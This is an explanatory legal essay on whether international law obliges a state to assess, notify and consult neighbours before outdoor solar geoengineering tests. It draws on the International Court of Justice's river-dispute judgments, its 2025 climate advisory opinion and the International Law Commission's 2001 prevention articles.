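# Duties to assess, notify and consult before outdoor solar geoengineering experiments

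## Outdoor tests and the duties a state may owe before them

Solar geoengineering, which official documents call solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Scientists have modelled it for more than fifty years, but nobody has deployed it at a scale that would change the climate. A handful of research groups and companies have carried out, or tried to carry out, outdoor tests. These are experiments that release material or change conditions in the open environment, at any scale below deployment. Because winds carry particles across borders, a test in one country may concern others. International law may then oblige the state where the test takes place to check beforehand whether the test could cause harm abroad, to study that potential harm, and to notify and consult the states at risk.

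### Two methods, and what a test can show

Researchers have given most attention to stratospheric aerosol injection, which places reflective particles, or gases that form them, in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally and cool the planet for a year or two. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Solar Radiation Modification*, a panel of independent scientists put the release height at roughly 25 kilometres. They estimated that releasing about as much material as a large eruption every year could cool the planet by up to one degree, and they cited costs as low as $20 billion for that degree. The greenhouse gases would remain in the atmosphere, so if the releases stopped, the particles would settle out and the warming they had masked could return very fast.

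In marine cloud brightening, ships or shore stations spray fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the sea. The particles spread the cloud's water over more and smaller droplets, so the cloud reflects more sunlight. The salt falls out of the air within days, which keeps the brightening fairly close to the spraying. Particles in the stratosphere last a year or more and travel around much of the globe, so it is harder to say which countries a release concerns.

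Most knowledge about the effects of either method comes from climate models. The models consistently show that stratospheric aerosol injection could start to lower the average global temperature within months. Their regional projections are much less reliable. Lazard (2026) explains in *Planetary Power* that the projections for some places differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Part of that uncertainty comes from differences in how the models represent physical processes, and part from the climate's chaotic natural variability, which no research will remove.

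Small outdoor tests can help researchers study physical processes. Instruments flown through a plume in the stratosphere can measure how particles clump, how quickly the plume spreads and what chemical reactions occur on the particles. Over the sea, instruments can measure how much of the sprayed salt reaches the cloud. Models need such measurements as inputs, and a laboratory chamber can reproduce the temperature and pressure of the stratosphere but not the turbulence of open air. A small test cannot show how a deployment would affect a monsoon, because the effect would be too small to distinguish from natural variability. Detecting it would require cooling a large region for years, which is already close to deployment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since learning the risks may require tests and large tests could bring about some of those risks.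 For a state deciding whether to permit a test, this means that the tests that could reveal the most about harm abroad are also the most likely to cause it.

The field has become much busier. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. A month earlier, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) announced a roadmap of 45 research activities meant to settle whether anyone could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection responsibly. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes a start-up that hopes to sell to governments.

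### Treaty and custom

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, or formally consented to it. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it binds them without a treaty.

No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. In SRM360's *Does International Law Prohibit SRM?*, Josh Horton and Linus Boselius reviewed the most relevant treaties and found none that prohibits research, outdoor tests or deployment. The UN's main climate treaty does not address the subject. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity urged countries to refrain from geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, but their decision is not binding and exempts small-scale scientific studies. The United States is not a party to that convention. A 1977 treaty on environmental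 modification bans only hostile uses. In 2013 negotiators agreed an amendment on marine geoengineering to the London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea. The amendment covers only ocean fertilisation, although the parties are considering whether to add marine cloud brightening. By April 2026 only nine countries had ratified it, of the 38 needed to bring it into force.

The Espoo Convention regulates environmental assessment across borders in some detail, but only for its parties. Customary international law applies to other states and to whatever Espoo leaves out. Jesse Reynolds, a specialist in solar geoengineering law, described custom as a "catch-all" in Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and International Law*.

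The relevant rule of customary international law is the duty of prevention, which requires a state to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states and of areas beyond national jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, confirmed in an advisory opinion of July 2025 that this duty extends to the climate system. The Court was asked about greenhouse gases and did not rule on solar geoengineering, so applying its reasoning to an outdoor test means arguing from the general rule. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explains the duty more fully. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law. States never turned its articles into a treaty, but the Court relied on the commentary in 2025 when it explained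 how much care a state owes.

### Care, and what counts as a failure of care

The duty of prevention requires a state to act with due diligence, which is a standard of conduct and not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. For example, a woman might want to fell a tall tree near her neighbour's greenhouse. She checks which way it leans, ropes it, waits for a still day and talks to the neighbour first. If a freak gust drops the tree on the greenhouse, she has still taken the care that anyone could reasonably ask of her. A man who fells his tree without looking has been careless, even if it happens to land on his own lawn and nothing breaks.

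States must use the means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm, and a state that does so has met its duty even if harm follows. Brunnée points out in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that, under the 2025 opinion, a careless state can breach the duty of prevention even if no harm occurs. The required level of care rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, and it is higher for a rich state with well-developed institutions than for a poor one.

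Before an outdoor test, a state may owe both substantive and procedural duties. The substantive duty is to take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. The procedural duties are to assess the risk, notify other states and consult them. A state can breach one kind of duty without breaching the other, and the International Court of Justice treats them as obligations for which a state may have to answer separately. In practice the duties depend on each other, because a government that has not assessed a test can hardly know which precautions to take.

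For solar geoengineering, the procedural duties are likely to matter more for some time. Nobody can yet say with confidence what a large release would do to a particular country, so a claim about the harm itself would be hard to prove. But an outsider can check whether a government carried out an assessment or sent a notification.

### How the duties reach a laboratory or a company

These duties fall on states, so a university, charity or start-up that releases particles does not itself owe the duty of prevention. The duty affects such bodies only once a government has turned it into domestic law or practice, such as a permit condition, a clause in a research grant or a regulation on what people may release into the air.

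The International Court of Justice held that a state's rules must cover private as well as public operators and be backed by enforcement and monitoring. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary of the opinion, quotes the court's statement that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions. The idea is much older than the opinion. After chemicals from the Swiss firm Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

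A government also cannot excuse its failure to act by arguing that its own law gave it no power to do so. Britain made a similar argument in the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, a dispute with the United States over Britain's duties as a neutral. The tribunal objected that the British case overlooked a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The International Law Commission cites the arbitration in explaining due diligence, and it is relevant to outdoor tests because many countries have no domestic rules for them. In such a country, the state may fail in its own duty by allowing a company to release particles, even if the release is legal under domestic law.

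These duties fall on the state of origin, the one in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. Where more than one state could claim jurisdiction, the Commission gives priority to territory. Under this rule, Mexico, not the United States, was the state of origin when the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico in 2022. On the high seas, which belong to no state, the duties fall on the state whose flag the ship flies. This could easily apply to marine cloud brightening from a research vessel. A government that pays for a test in another country can make the money depend on a proper assessment, but the host state must still meet its own duties.

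### The order of steps

A state that wants to carry out these duties, or an observer who wants to judge whether it did, can take them in this order:

1. Screen the planned test. The state checks whether it risks significant harm abroad. The International Law Commission counts this search as part of the duty of prevention, which would otherwise reward governments for not looking.
2. Assess it. If there is such a risk, the state sees to it that someone studies the likely effects before the test starts, in an environmental impact assessment (EIA). Custom leaves the contents of the EIA largely to each state.
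3. Notify the affected states, meaning those whose territory or environment the test may harm, of the plan and its risks.
4. Consult them in good faith about how to prevent or reduce the risk. They have a right to take part in managing it, but no veto over the test.
5. Decide whether to permit the test, refuse it or attach conditions, in the light of what the earlier steps brought out.
6. Monitor the test as it runs, and go back to an earlier step if the facts change. The Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

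Legal Planet lists two more customary duties, informing the public and preparing emergency plans. These run alongside the other steps and have no fixed place in the sequence.

Customary international law does not require a state to notify or consult anyone if an honest screening finds no risk of significant harm abroad. Even where that risk exists, the International Court of Justice requires notification and consultation only when they are necessary to work out the right preventive measures.

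### A threshold that small tests may never reach

Nearly everything therefore depends on the first step, where the threshold of "significant" harm fits the actual dispute badly. The International Law Commission uses the word to mean harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The harm must be a real detriment to something like health, property, farming or the environment in another state, and the risk of it depends on both probability and magnitude. The tests so far have been tiny, and as of 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board knew of none at large scale. It is hard to trace a path from one balloon with a small load of particles to a measurable loss in a neighbouring country.

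Most objectors worry about where outdoor tests will lead. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, says in *It's extremely controversial* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that people have typically seen geoengineering as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. Others fear that research will build the knowledge and commercial interest that make deployment hard to stop, and that one country will then cool the planet at another's expense. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call to end public funding of the research, and African environment ministers asked in 2025 for an agreement not to use the technology. In March 2024, Harvard University cancelled its planned outdoor test under strong public pressure.

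The Commission's articles leave little room for worries about a test's political effects, because they apply only to harm from the physical consequences of an activity. The commentary gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes, but not the risk that someone later fires the weapons in a war, because that use does not follow from the nature of storing them. By the same reasoning, a physically harmless release would fall outside the articles even if it made deployment politically easier, since deployment would require a separate decision.

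The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that states must assess the possible cumulative effects of their acts and of the activities planned under their jurisdiction, including activities too small to matter alone. They must also consider the long-term risks that current activities might pose. These duties distinguish the first test in a planned series of growing releases from a single flight with nothing to follow it, and a government that screened only the first flight in such a series would be open to criticism. The duties are much harder to apply to a deployment that nobody has yet planned, which is what most of the objectors have in mind.

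## What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice has never ruled on an outdoor solar geoengineering experiment. Its rules on assessment, notification and consultation come from two river disputes and its 2025 advisory opinion on greenhouse gases. A judgment binds only the parties to the case, and an advisory opinion is not binding. But in all three the Court was describing customary international law, which applies to every state, and governments and other courts usually accept its description. Lawyers cite these texts by paragraph, so readers will need the paragraph numbers to check a government's reasoning.

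### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The general duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA) dates from the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. Uruguay had authorised two large pulp mills on its side of a river shared with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of such plans. The country then had to notify the other through the commission, unless the commission found that the plan did not threaten significant damage. Uruguay authorised both mills without informing the commission. It sent Argentina the environmental assessments about three weeks after authorising one mill and roughly half a year after authorising the other.

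The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under the treaty. Argentina did not prove that the mill then in operation was polluting the river unlawfully.

Much of what the Court wrote about notification rests on that treaty and does not bind other states, but it gives a good idea of what the Court expects a notification to achieve. The other country needs the fullest possible information, early enough to negotiate changes, so the notification must come before the notifying state decides whether the project is environmentally acceptable (paragraphs 113 to 120). Information that reached the commission from the mill companies did not count as notification, because the duty lay on Uruguay (paragraph 110). By analogy, a start-up's press release would not fulfil a government's duty to notify. The treaty also barred Uruguay from building during the negotiations, but once the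 negotiating period had ended it could build, even though the case was still before the Court.

Two passages apply beyond the treaty. In paragraph 101 the Court traced the duty of prevention to the old rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. In paragraph 204 it said that states had so widely accepted the practice of assessing projects for harm abroad that an EIA "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The duty arises when a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. A state that plans such works without an EIA has not acted with due diligence.

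The Court said very little about what an environmental impact assessment (EIA) must contain. Argentina argued that Uruguay's assessments were unsatisfactory, citing the Espoo Convention and the UN Environment Programme's 1987 guidelines, but neither country was a party to Espoo and the guidelines were not binding. The Court held in paragraph 205 that each state determines the content of an EIA, in its legislation or when it authorises the project. The state must consider the project's nature and size, its likely harm, and the need for due diligence in the assessment. The Court itself settled only the timing, requiring an EIA before the project begins and monitoring of its effects once operations start, where necessary for as long as the project lasts.

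The Court was easily satisfied with the contents of this EIA. Argentina complained that nobody had studied other sites, but the Court noted that Botnia, the company behind one of the mills, had evaluated four. The Court also found that the texts Argentina relied on created no legal obligation to consult the people living nearby, though Uruguay had consulted them. A government could therefore design quite a short assessment for a short balloon flight, provided that the assessment seriously examined harm abroad and was finished before the launch.

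### Whether a breach of procedure is also a breach of substance

The two countries also disagreed about how the procedural duties relate to the substantive duty to prevent harm. Argentina argued that they were indivisible, so a state that skipped the procedure automatically breached the substantive duty too. Uruguay replied that procedure was only a means to an end, and that the Court should examine each duty separately.

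The International Court of Justice largely agreed with Uruguay. In paragraphs 77 to 79 it accepted that the procedural and substantive duties have a "functional link", because the procedure helps states to prevent harm. But it found that nothing in the treaty makes a breach of one kind of duty automatically a breach of the other. The rule that a state answers for each separately comes from this finding.

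The Court added that the link can break when a state skips the procedure and later abandons the project. For example, if a government approved a particle release without telling its neighbours and then cancelled it after protests, there would be no harm left to prevent. The Court did not say that cancelling the project also erases the procedural breach.

### Dredging and a road on the San Juan River

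Five years later the Court had to apply the duty to works that were not industrial. Nicaragua was dredging the lower San Juan River, which belongs to it, to make the river easier to navigate. Costa Rica was building a road along the right bank, which forms part of the border. Each country sued the other for failing to assess and notify, and both cases ended in one judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015). (Nicaragua had also dug channels on Costa Rican soil. The Court treated that as a breach of sovereignty, which is a different matter.)

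Paragraph 104 is the most useful passage for outdoor tests because the Court explained there that the principle behind the 2010 ruling applies generally to proposed activities that may cause significant harm across a border. It therefore no longer matters whether a scientific experiment counts as an "industrial" activity.

The same paragraph lays down the order of screening, assessment, notification and consultation. A state need not carry out an EIA if screening finds no risk of significant harm. After an EIA, the state must notify and consult only if the EIA confirms the risk and consultation is necessary to decide how to reduce it.

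Under customary international law, a neighbour may hear of a project only after the state of origin has finished its assessment, and may never hear of it if that assessment finds no risk of significant transboundary harm. Under the 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, by contrast, the notified country could help ensure that the assessment was complete.

Costa Rica feared that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River would draw water away from the Colorado River, a branch that carries about 90 per cent of the San Juan's water through Costa Rican territory, and damage a protected wetland. In 2006 Nicaragua had studied the effects on its own environment, and according to the Court that study also included a finding that the Colorado would lose no significant flow. Experts for both countries later agreed with this finding. Nicaragua put the loss at less than 2 per cent of the water flowing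 into the Colorado, and Costa Rica offered no higher figure.

The Court held in paragraph 105 that the programme planned in 2006 carried no risk of significant harm abroad, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out a transboundary EIA. The Court therefore held in paragraph 108 that Nicaragua did not have to notify or consult Costa Rica either.

During the hearings Nicaragua promised to carry out a new study before any substantial expansion of the dredging. The study would cover the risk to Costa Rica, and Nicaragua would notify and consult Costa Rica as part of it. The Court noted this promise in paragraph 112. Its finding of no risk covered only the programme as Nicaragua had planned it in 2006. A government that has cleared one small release of particles could not safely rely on that clearance for a much larger one.

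Costa Rica's lawyers told the Court that the government had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build the road. They described the road as modest, clearly not a highway, and partly built on existing tracks. They said its only possible effect was to add some sediment to a river that already carried a great deal. The Court agreed in paragraph 154 that a preliminary assessment is one acceptable way to check for risk, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had made one.

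The Court therefore judged the risk for itself, as it stood at the end of 2010, from the nature and magnitude of the project and the context in which Costa Rica was to build it. Paragraph 155 contains the details:

- The road was nearly 160 km long and ran beside the river for 108.2 km. About half of that stretch was entirely new.
- About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, nearly 18 km lay within 50 metres, and in places the road came within 5 metres. Much of it crossed slopes, and almost a quarter crossed land that had been forest, so soil could easily wash into the river. Hurricanes, tropical storms or earthquakes could make the erosion worse.
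- The road passed through one internationally protected wetland in Costa Rica and close to another in Nicaragua, which meant that the surroundings were especially sensitive.

The Court concluded that the road carried a risk of significant harm and that Costa Rica should have carried out an environmental impact assessment (EIA) before building it. The importance of context suggests that spraying the same amount of sea salt might require no EIA over the open ocean but require one beside another country's protected reef.

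### Emergencies and late studies

Costa Rica also argued that Nicaragua's occupation of disputed land nearby had created an emergency that excused it from carrying out an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 157 that an exemption in Costa Rican law could not affect a duty under international law. A state's freedom to choose the content of an EIA does not extend to choosing whether to carry one out.

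The facts did not support Costa Rica's claim of an emergency. The road would take years to finish and gave access to only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might need to evacuate. Costa Rica had shown no imminent threat of fighting along the route, and it declared the emergency only after work had begun. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether a real emergency could ever excuse a state from the duty to assess (paragraph 159).

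A government might argue that the climate emergency leaves no time to assess a test. The Court's reasoning about the road would count heavily against that argument, because an experiment whose results would feed into models over several years would do little about an imminent danger, and a few months' delay would do it little harm.

Costa Rica also pointed to its own studies: a management plan in 2012, an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" in 2013 and a follow-up in 2015. The Court rejected them in paragraph 161 because they examined damage from existing stretches of road and did not evaluate the risk of future harm. The main study came about three years after construction started. Measurements that a research team publishes after a flight may satisfy the duty to monitor, but on this reasoning they cannot replace an assessment done before the flight.

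Nicaragua then failed to prove that the road, which contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment, had done it significant harm. Costa Rica had still breached its duty to carry out an EIA, which confirms the Court's 2010 holding that a state can breach a procedural duty without breaching a substantive one.

The Court declined in paragraph 168 to examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had not carried out the EIA on which notification would have depended. A state that skips the assessment may therefore face a ruling on that failure alone. The Court also rejected Nicaragua's argument under the Convention on Biological Diversity, holding in paragraph 164 that the convention's article on impact assessment provides for states to introduce suitable procedures but does not itself oblige them to carry out an EIA for a given project.

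### The state that finds no risk

The weak point of this sequence is that the state of origin does the first check of its own project, and its neighbours may not learn of the project in time to disagree. In the dredging case, the Court also relied partly on expert evidence given years after Nicaragua planned the work.

*Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* called this a "backward looking approach". A country can choose a judge ad hoc for a single case when the bench includes no judge of its nationality, and Costa Rica had chosen Dugard. He still agreed with the majority that Costa Rica had broken the law over its road, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as loyalty to Costa Rica.

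Dugard worried that a state could skip the EIA, wait to be sued, and then argue that it had never needed one because nobody had proved any harm. In his view, a state has to judge the risk when it plans the project, and by a lower standard than the one for proving harm, because the question at that stage is only whether there is a risk. He thought the Court had assessed risk this way for the road but not for the dredging.

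Dugard also read the evidence differently. Before the dredging began, Nicaragua had prepared terms of reference for a study of it, the study itself and a design report. Dugard found nothing in these documents about possible effects on Costa Rican territory, including the wetland. In 2011 an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention, the treaty on wetlands, reported that changes to the river would alter the wetlands of both countries, and that studies should come before the work. Nicaragua objected that this report was an unfinished draft. Dugard concluded that it was still unknown whether the dredging as planned in 2006 had posed a risk to the Colorado.

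The majority's position still has much to support it. Paragraph 105 is worded as a finding about the 2006 plan, and later evidence can legitimately help show how risky a plan was. Costa Rica's own main expert saw no evidence that the dredging had significantly affected the Colorado. Finding a breach would have meant requiring an EIA for a project that both sides' experts considered harmless to the river's flow. A preliminary check would also be pointless if every project near a border needed a full EIA. Nicaragua had at least done some study before it started, while Costa Rica could not show that it had checked anything.

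The majority's case is weaker on the wetland. The Court singled out the experts' agreement about the flow of the Colorado, and in the same sentence it dismissed the risk to the wetland with a general reference to the evidence on file.

Outdoor tests are likely to raise this problem. Suppose a government lets a company release a few kilograms of particles without any check, and everyone later agrees that the release could not have hurt anyone. The government failed to find out whether there was a risk, which the wording of paragraph 104 requires, but the outcome of the dredging case implies that it owed neither an EIA nor a notification. The Court has not decided whether failing to check would itself be a breach. In the road case, the breach it declared was the failure to carry out an EIA for a project that did carry a risk.

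A written, dated check that covers cross-border effects and is made before the release would protect the government on either view. Dugard read the road case as requiring the state to prove that it made such a check, so an undocumented conversation between officials would be of little use.

### How much freedom a state has

Other judges also worried about the lack of detail in the Court's ruling. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* agrees with the ruling on the road but complains that international law offers almost no guidance on when a state must carry out an EIA or what it must contain. Bhandari worried that governments would abuse their discretion by labelling projects harmless.

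The Espoo Convention lists types of project, such as oil refineries, motorways and large dams, and his remedy was to require an EIA automatically for any project of a listed type near a border. Other projects could still need one on their merits. He also wanted a state that pleads an emergency to bear a heavy burden of proof. A list of this kind would stop a government from approving a refinery near a border without an EIA, but it would be less useful for a new technology, which would first have to be added to the list.

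The two judges differed on how much existing law already requires. Bhandari thought one could plausibly argue that there are no binding minimum standards for the content of an EIA, and he suggested some based on the UN Environment Programme's guidelines. Dugard thought it simply incorrect to read the 2010 judgment as leaving everything to domestic law. A state may choose who conducts the assessment, its format and its timetable, but in his view a document that does not evaluate possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states is not an EIA.

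Dugard's argument seems stronger. The Court requires due diligence in *conducting* the assessment, and it is hard to see how a state could diligently assess the risk of harm abroad without considering such harm. But separate opinions do not have the authority of the judgment, and Bhandari was right to worry about how little a government can get away with in practice.

### What the 2025 opinion adds

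In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied these rules to the climate. It treated both procedural and substantive duties as parts of due diligence (paragraphs 289 and 295). Dugard had wanted the duty to carry out an EIA to be separate from due diligence, because he found due diligence too vague and too easy to apply in hindsight. But the Court also held that the existence of a risk of significant harm must be determined objectively (paragraph 300), so a government cannot escape its duties just by believing that a project is safe. The Court did not say whether an objective observer may use evidence that emerged later, so the problem in the dredging case remains.

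The opinion does not mention solar geoengineering, so applying its more specific passages to a test requires some inference. The basic duty to check a test for risk can be applied with very little inference, because the 2015 rule already covers proposed activities in general.

The Court described the environmental impact assessment (EIA) for industrial projects as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment" (paragraph 297). The form of the assessment should suit the risk. For greenhouse gases, states may use general procedures that cover many activities together, but should carry out individual EIAs for particularly significant projects (paragraph 298). A government might infer that it could assess small balloon flights as a group, which seems sensible if the flights are alike. However, the Court had in mind countless diffuse sources of emissions,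 and a handful of flights with known dates and loads is much easier to assess one by one.

**Scientific information.** States must actively seek the information they need to judge how probable and serious a harm might be, so far as their resources allow (paragraph 283). The standard of care can also rise as knowledge improves (paragraph 284). If this applies to tests, a wealthy government could not approve a release on the ground that nobody had told it of any danger. It would also have to revisit an old assessment if an earlier flight had produced surprising measurements. The Court did not suggest that the need for knowledge excuses a state from assessing the experiment that provides it. Supporters of research might cite the same passage in favour of small tests, since they produce information about risks, but the Court was writing about what a state must know to prevent harm.

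In 2010 the Court accepted that a precautionary approach could be relevant but refused to shift the burden of proof onto Uruguay. In 2025 it went further and made precaution part of due diligence. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 294). This implies that a government cannot ignore a credible warning about a test, for example that a new kind of particle might damage ozone, just because the science is unsettled.

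This is a fairly safe inference, but it has limits. The Court used precaution to determine how much care a state must take. It did not hold that every uncertainty amounts to a risk of significant harm, which a state would need to find before it had to carry out an EIA. Supporters of solar geoengineering can also invoke precaution. Under the version the Court quoted, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, uncertainty should not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage, and supporters may well argue that solar geoengineering is such a measure.

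Paragraph 286 is the passage closest to solar geoengineering. In it, the Court expects states to use readily available technologies that can prevent or reduce harm, but to use them with "prudence and caution" when they "pose further risks". In paragraph 285, the Court acknowledges that a measure against climate change might itself threaten significant harm in another country, a description that fits solar geoengineering quite well.

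Even so, one has to infer that the Court would count solar geoengineering among these technologies, although the greenhouse gases would stay in the air, and that a passage about using a technology also covers experiments with it. "Prudence and caution" is a standard of care that doesn't prescribe a procedure. It would support a demand for careful conditions on a test, but it neither bans nor permits one.

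The Court also called the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate system "stringent" (paragraph 138). Its reason was that the risk from greenhouse gases is beyond dispute. Nobody could claim that about a small release of particles, so the stringent standard does not automatically apply to a small solar geoengineering experiment. A large programme meant to alter the climate would be a much stronger candidate.

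### Notification "sometimes", and a climate that everyone shares

The Court was cautious about notification, writing in paragraph 299 that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult. It repeated the two conditions from 2015 and added that notification and consultation are "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. Its example was a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions.

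Opponents of solar geoengineering could use that addition to avoid the restriction to physical harm in the International Law Commission's articles. They might argue that if a test weakens the will to cut emissions, it "significantly affects collective efforts", and the state must notify others whatever the test does physically. This argument has two weaknesses. The added sentence directly follows the condition that there must be a risk of significant harm, and it reads more naturally as a comment on when the duty to notify is most pressing than as a separate ground for notification. It would also be difficult to show that one small experiment significantly affected the world's climate policy. The argument would be stronger against a government that announced a funded programme leading to deployment.

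In paragraph 302 the International Court of Justice called the climate system "a resource shared by all States". It was discussing the duty to co-operate, and drew no conclusion about who must be notified. But in its 2010 judgment, the Court had singled out shared resources as a case in which an EIA is especially necessary. A natural inference from the two statements is that a release large enough to risk significant harm to the climate would require an EIA, and that the state of origin might have to treat every other country as potentially affected. This inference does not help a country that objects to a test too small to alter the climate, which would have to point to a risk to something more specific, such as its own air, water or wildlife.

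## Deciding whether a test risks significant harm abroad

The International Court of Justice requires a state to check a planned activity for risk before it begins, but the Court has written very little about how to do so. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention give more detail. They do not bind states in their own right, because the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but they are still the best available guide to what a careful government should ask.

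Two hypothetical releases into the stratosphere illustrate these questions. In the first, a research group releases a few kilograms of particles from a balloon. In the second, a company releases several thousand tonnes over a year. Even the larger release would probably not cool the planet detectably, because it is tiny compared with the roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide that Mount Pinatubo put into the stratosphere in 1991.

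### Who decides, and at what date

The state of origin is responsible for deciding whether a test risks significant harm abroad. Under Article 6 of the 2001 articles, it must require its prior permission, in any form it chooses, for any activity that carries this risk. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in a June draft of its commentary that this obliges the state to find out whether such activities are taking place. The scientists or the company will usually do the technical work, because they know the payload. But the state has not really screened a release if the company certifies it as harmless and nobody in government examines the certificate.

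Governments are most likely to miss small releases. A weather balloon can carry a few kilograms of material, and where such launches need no permit, officials may first learn of one from the newspapers. Releasing thousands of tonnes would take hundreds of flights by large aircraft, which a government could hardly overlook.

The state has to judge the risk before the release. The International Law Commission measures that risk by what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known at the time. If no such observer could have foreseen the harm that followed, the activity did not involve a risk in the legal sense, but a danger the observer would have seen counts as a risk even if the organisers were unaware of it. For the same reason, the absence of harm afterwards does not prove that a release was safe to approve. This supports Judge ad hoc Dugard's complaint that the Court relied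 on hindsight in the dredging case, at least on which date matters.

The duty to look for risks continues after the first assessment. Article 6 also requires permission for any change that may turn a harmless activity into a risky one. A group cleared to release two kilograms of chalk dust should therefore expect to go back to the government if it wants to switch to a particle that nobody has released before.

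### What evidence the state needs

How much evidence the state should gather depends on the release. In its June draft, the International Law Commission listed some factors that determine how much care is reasonable: the size of the operation, its location, special climate conditions and the materials used. These overlap with the nature, magnitude and context that the Court examined in the road case.

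For a balloon test that releases a few kilograms of particles, a competent official could set out the evidence in two or three pages. These would cover what the particles are made of, how high the balloon will release them, where the wind will carry them, and what published research has found about their toxicity and effect on ozone.

The larger release would need modelling. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, note that sulphate particles may increase stratospheric ozone loss, that other particles may affect ozone too, and that the extent depends partly on the injection method. They were writing about deployment, which would involve far more than a few thousand tonnes. But the same reactions would occur at the smaller scale, and a government could not know the effect was negligible until someone had calculated it.

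The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities to its articles but decided against it. A list would be incomplete and soon outdated, and the risk usually depends on how and where people carry out the activity. Without a list, a government has to examine each kind of release and cannot clear a new technique just because nobody has yet named it as dangerous.

The burden of proof may matter a great deal if another country later disputes the result. The June draft put a heavier burden on the state of origin to prove its compliance than on the complaining states. The Court refused to shift the burden in 2010, but a government would be unwise to rely on that refusal, since Costa Rica later failed to prove that it had carried out a preliminary check.

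### What makes harm significant

Significant harm must be more than detectable, and it must be measurable by what the International Law Commission calls "factual and objective standards". The Commission treats lesser effects between countries as tolerable, since ordinary lawful activities in one country constantly have small effects on others.

Fine particles in particular can be detected at levels far too low to cause significant harm. A sensitive instrument might pick up traces of an unusual mineral hundreds of kilometres from the launch site. That would prove the wind had carried the particles across a border, but not that they had done any damage.

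A state screening a test that releases a few kilograms of material has to ask whether anyone abroad could suffer a measurable loss of health, property, crops or wildlife. The answer will almost always be no, unless the material is highly toxic or most of it comes down in one place. If a test releases thousands of tonnes, the losses may well still be insignificant, but the state cannot assume so. It needs figures, such as how much ozone the particles might destroy and how much acid might fall on a neighbour's lakes.

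The Commission accepts that deciding whether harm is "significant" involves a value judgement as well as measurement, and that this judgement can change over time. A loss may be considered minor until scientists or the public come to value what is being lost. For example, most governments today would worry about a slight thinning of the ozone layer, but few would have in 1960.

Article 2 covers harm in another state's territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction or control, whether or not the two states share a border. This includes foreign ships and platforms on the high seas, but not the open ocean itself, which belongs to no state. The customary duty of prevention is wider and also protects areas beyond national jurisdiction. A state that used only the Commission's definition to screen a marine cloud brightening test could therefore miss harm to the open ocean that the customary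 duty requires it to consider.

### Combining probability with magnitude

The International Law Commission defined risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the harm it would cause. That combined effect must reach a significant level. A high probability of significant harm meets this threshold, as does a low probability of disastrous harm, which is typical of what the Commission calls ultrahazardous activities. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not. The Commission set the threshold at this level so that states would not owe these duties for virtually every activity.

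It gave no formula. Multiplying the probability of harm by its size would produce roughly the right pattern, but this is little help when nobody knows the probability.

A test that releases a few kilograms of a familiar material is unlikely to cause harm, and the small mass keeps even the worst plausible case far short of a disaster. The Commission wanted to exclude such tiny chances of modest damage. A release of thousands of tonnes could do much more damage, so the state would have to consider not only the expected outcome but also unlikely ones, such as the particles destroying far more ozone than the models predict.

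The definition fits full deployment awkwardly. The Commission drew on a 1990 code about accidental pollution of rivers and lakes, and its commentary deals mainly with things going wrong. Deployment would almost certainly affect other countries even if everything went to plan, and governments would argue about which countries lost by it and how badly. Article 2 is not limited to accidents, so those losses would still count.

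### The 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere

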